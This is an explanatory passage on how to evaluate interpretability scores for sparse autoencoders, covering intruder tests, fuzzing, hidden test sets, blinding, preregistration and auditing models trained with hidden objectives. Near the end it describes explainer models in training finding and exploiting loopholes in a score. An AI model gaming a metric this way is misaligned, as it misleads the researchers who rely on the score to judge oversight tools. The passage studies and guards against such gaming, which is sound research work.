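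People picked the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features of SAEs for a small language model, and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. The table shows how closely four automated scores tracked human accuracy on these features.

| Automated score | Correlation with human accuracy on the intruder test |
|---|---|
| Intruder test with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
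| Example embedding | 0.48 |

The comparison favours the intruder test because Claude did the same task as the people, while the other scores came from different tasks. The human raters were the paper's authors, and they saw only 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature, so each human score is uncertain by about 12 percentage points. Still, Claude seems to detect much the same patterns as people do. It also tended to give features lower interpretability scores than the people did, which is reassuring because a model that relied on patterns too convoluted for people would have done better than them.

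The test needs a capable model, since Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time. Example embedding is a faster alternative, in which a small network turns each text into a list of numbers and the score measures whether a feature's active texts lie closer to each other than to inactive ones. The score barely depends on which token is active, which probably explains its low correlation.

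Neither test involves a label, so neither can detect a wrong one. A feature that fires only on "vegetables" in a random model would presumably score very well on the intruder test. The intruder test is most useful for finding the source of an improvement. If two SAEs score equally well on it but one has a better fuzzing score, the explainer probably accounts for some of the difference.

### Limiting what people can gain from a score

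Researchers should never judge a method by a score they trained or selected it on. Rescoring on new texts removes the effect of luck but not of flaws in the test, so the final comparison needs a different kind of measure as well as new texts. For example, an explainer trained on detection scores could be judged by a discrimination score. This mostly takes discipline, because the team must not train on the second measure even though it would be a useful signal.

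*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods for locating the parts of a model that carry out a task. Researchers develop their methods on public data, then upload their results for evaluation on a private test set. In one task, a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The private version uses names and objects that don't occur in the public data, so a method that only works for Mary and John should do badly.

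Mueller and colleagues also chose two widely studied tasks and two that interpretability researchers had largely ignored, because working on the same tasks for years can produce gains that don't carry over to others. But all four tasks are now public, and only the items in the private test set are hidden. Each submission's score also reveals a little about that set, so a hidden test needs a limit on submissions.

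Hidden tasks would help auditing benchmarks even more. If AuditBench's organizers secretly replaced half of its behaviours, an agent that guessed from a memorized list of the old ones would succeed only

$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{10}{14}\approx 36\%$$

of the time instead of 71%, and almost never if they replaced all of them. Replacement costs a lot, because someone has to train new models for each behaviour and check that they have it. It also makes results from different years hard to compare unless some old tasks stay in use for a while.

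Blinding keeps investigators' expectations out of the result. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the teams didn't know which objective another group had trained into the model. In a comparison of labels, neither the investigator nor the judge who grades the answers should know whether the labels are real or shuffled. This is easy with AI agents, which can start each investigation without any memory of the last, but harder with people. Paulo and Belrose mixed up the order of features and hid how strongly the texts activated them, but as authors they knew what they hoped to find.

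Registering predictions in advance stops researchers from picking the most flattering result afterwards. Chanin's audit counted 34 scores in SAEBench. If these were independent and a new SAE was exactly as good as the old one, the chance that it would look significantly better on at least one of them is

$$1-0.975^{34}\approx 58\%$$

The scores overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a paper that reports whichever score improved will often be reporting noise. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. Registering a prediction is a simple way to make a claim falsifiable.

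In an audit from late 2026, Chen registered the decision rules for the main tests beforehand and marked every analysis chosen after seeing the data. When one planned test required two scorers and only one ran, Chen reported the result as undecided. Registration takes little more than time, but it doesn't make an insensitive test more sensitive. Chen's registered test for distorted rankings failed to detect distortions that Chen had planted.

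### From 0.82 to 0.85

Suppose a paper introduces a new SAE, reports that its fuzzing score, averaged over 1,000 features, rises from 0.82 to 0.85, and concludes that the SAE will help people oversee AI systems. All results in the table are invented.

| Measurement | Old SAE | New SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, as published | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Fuzzing, average of three training runs | 0.822 | 0.842 |
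| The same, with marks redrawn | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| The same, with shuffled labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fuzzing on a random model | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Discrimination score | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The first check is whether both numbers come from the same pipeline. If the 0.82 comes from an older paper that used longer texts or a different scorer, the two numbers aren't comparable. If the researchers tried ten versions and published the best, they must freeze that version before they repeat anything.

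Chanin's threshold of 0.016 doesn't apply directly because it belongs to a detection-style score, so the authors have to measure the noise in their own score. Suppose the standard deviation between training runs is 0.007. With three runs per design, the smallest reliable gap is $2.3\times 0.007\approx 0.016$. The new gap of 0.020 exceeds this, although a third of the published gain has disappeared because the published run scored high by chance.

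The next step is to redraw the marks so that counting them no longer helps. This matters even when both SAEs face the same kind of test. Chen examined two real dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 9B, the larger of which had a published fuzzing advantage of 0.03. The counting rule scored 0.028 lower on the larger dictionary's items, so the giveaway favored the smaller dictionary by about as much as the published difference. The larger dictionary's advantage remained after Chen removed the giveaway, and the advantage in the invented example also remains. Shuffled labels score near chance, which confirms that the scorer uses the labels.

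Half of the remaining gain of 0.02 also appears with the random model, which has learned nothing, so the new design partly just finds features that are easier to describe. The discrimination score doesn't improve at all. The results support the claim that the new SAE's labels predict activity slightly better on random text, but they provide no evidence that an auditor could more easily find the right feature among similar ones. If the authors also want to recommend particular features, those features' scores have to pass the Stability Check.

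Based on Chanin's training times and Paulo and colleagues' prices, these checks would take about 24 hours on one H100 and cost around $500, not including writing the labels. Most groups that can train an SAE can afford this.

A claim that a new SAE improves oversight needs to be tested in an audit, even if the SAE does better on every reported metric. AI agents would investigate hidden targets with the old SAE, the new SAE, the new SAE with shuffled labels, and the best tool that doesn't look inside the model. Researchers would register the improvement they expect beforehand and keep the judge blind. If the new SAE beats the old one but does no better than the version with shuffled labels, the labels didn't cause the improvement. If it does worse than the tool that doesn't look inside the model, an overseer has little reason to switch to it.

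Only the audit is strictly necessary, because an SAE could fail the fuzzing checks and still be useful. But an audit takes hundreds of runs to detect a difference of a few percentage points, so it makes sense to spend $500 on the checks first to see whether there is anything to test.

### Won't the repaired score become the next target?

Researchers will optimize repaired scores too. An explainer trained on the discrimination score could learn to list a few odd words that happen to separate a feature from its eight neighbours in the reference texts. Chen acknowledges that publishing the shortcuts could help somebody inflate their scores.

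A repair can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make gaming impossible. Suppose a month of honest work raises a team's score by 0.02 and a month of exploiting the test raises it by 0.05. A team under pressure will be tempted to exploit the test. If a repair reduces the gain from exploiting it to 0.01, honest work raises the score more, even though the weakness is still there. A repair can also change which work raises the score. When the test uses close neighbours, an explainer scores higher by writing "plural animal names" instead of "animals", so trying to raise the score now leads toward the label an auditor would want.

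This argument is weaker for training than for competition between people. A research team may never notice a small loophole in the score, but an explainer that writes thousands of labels in training will probably find it, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. A repaired score is therefore a reasonable basis for comparing papers, but anyone who trains on it also needs a separate measure that isn't used in training.

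Researchers can also check whether a score is becoming less informative by rerunning a small set of hidden audits each time a new generation of explainers appears. The audits show whether higher-scoring labels still lead to more successful investigations. When that link weakens, researchers should replace the score, even if nobody has worked out how the explainers are exploiting it.
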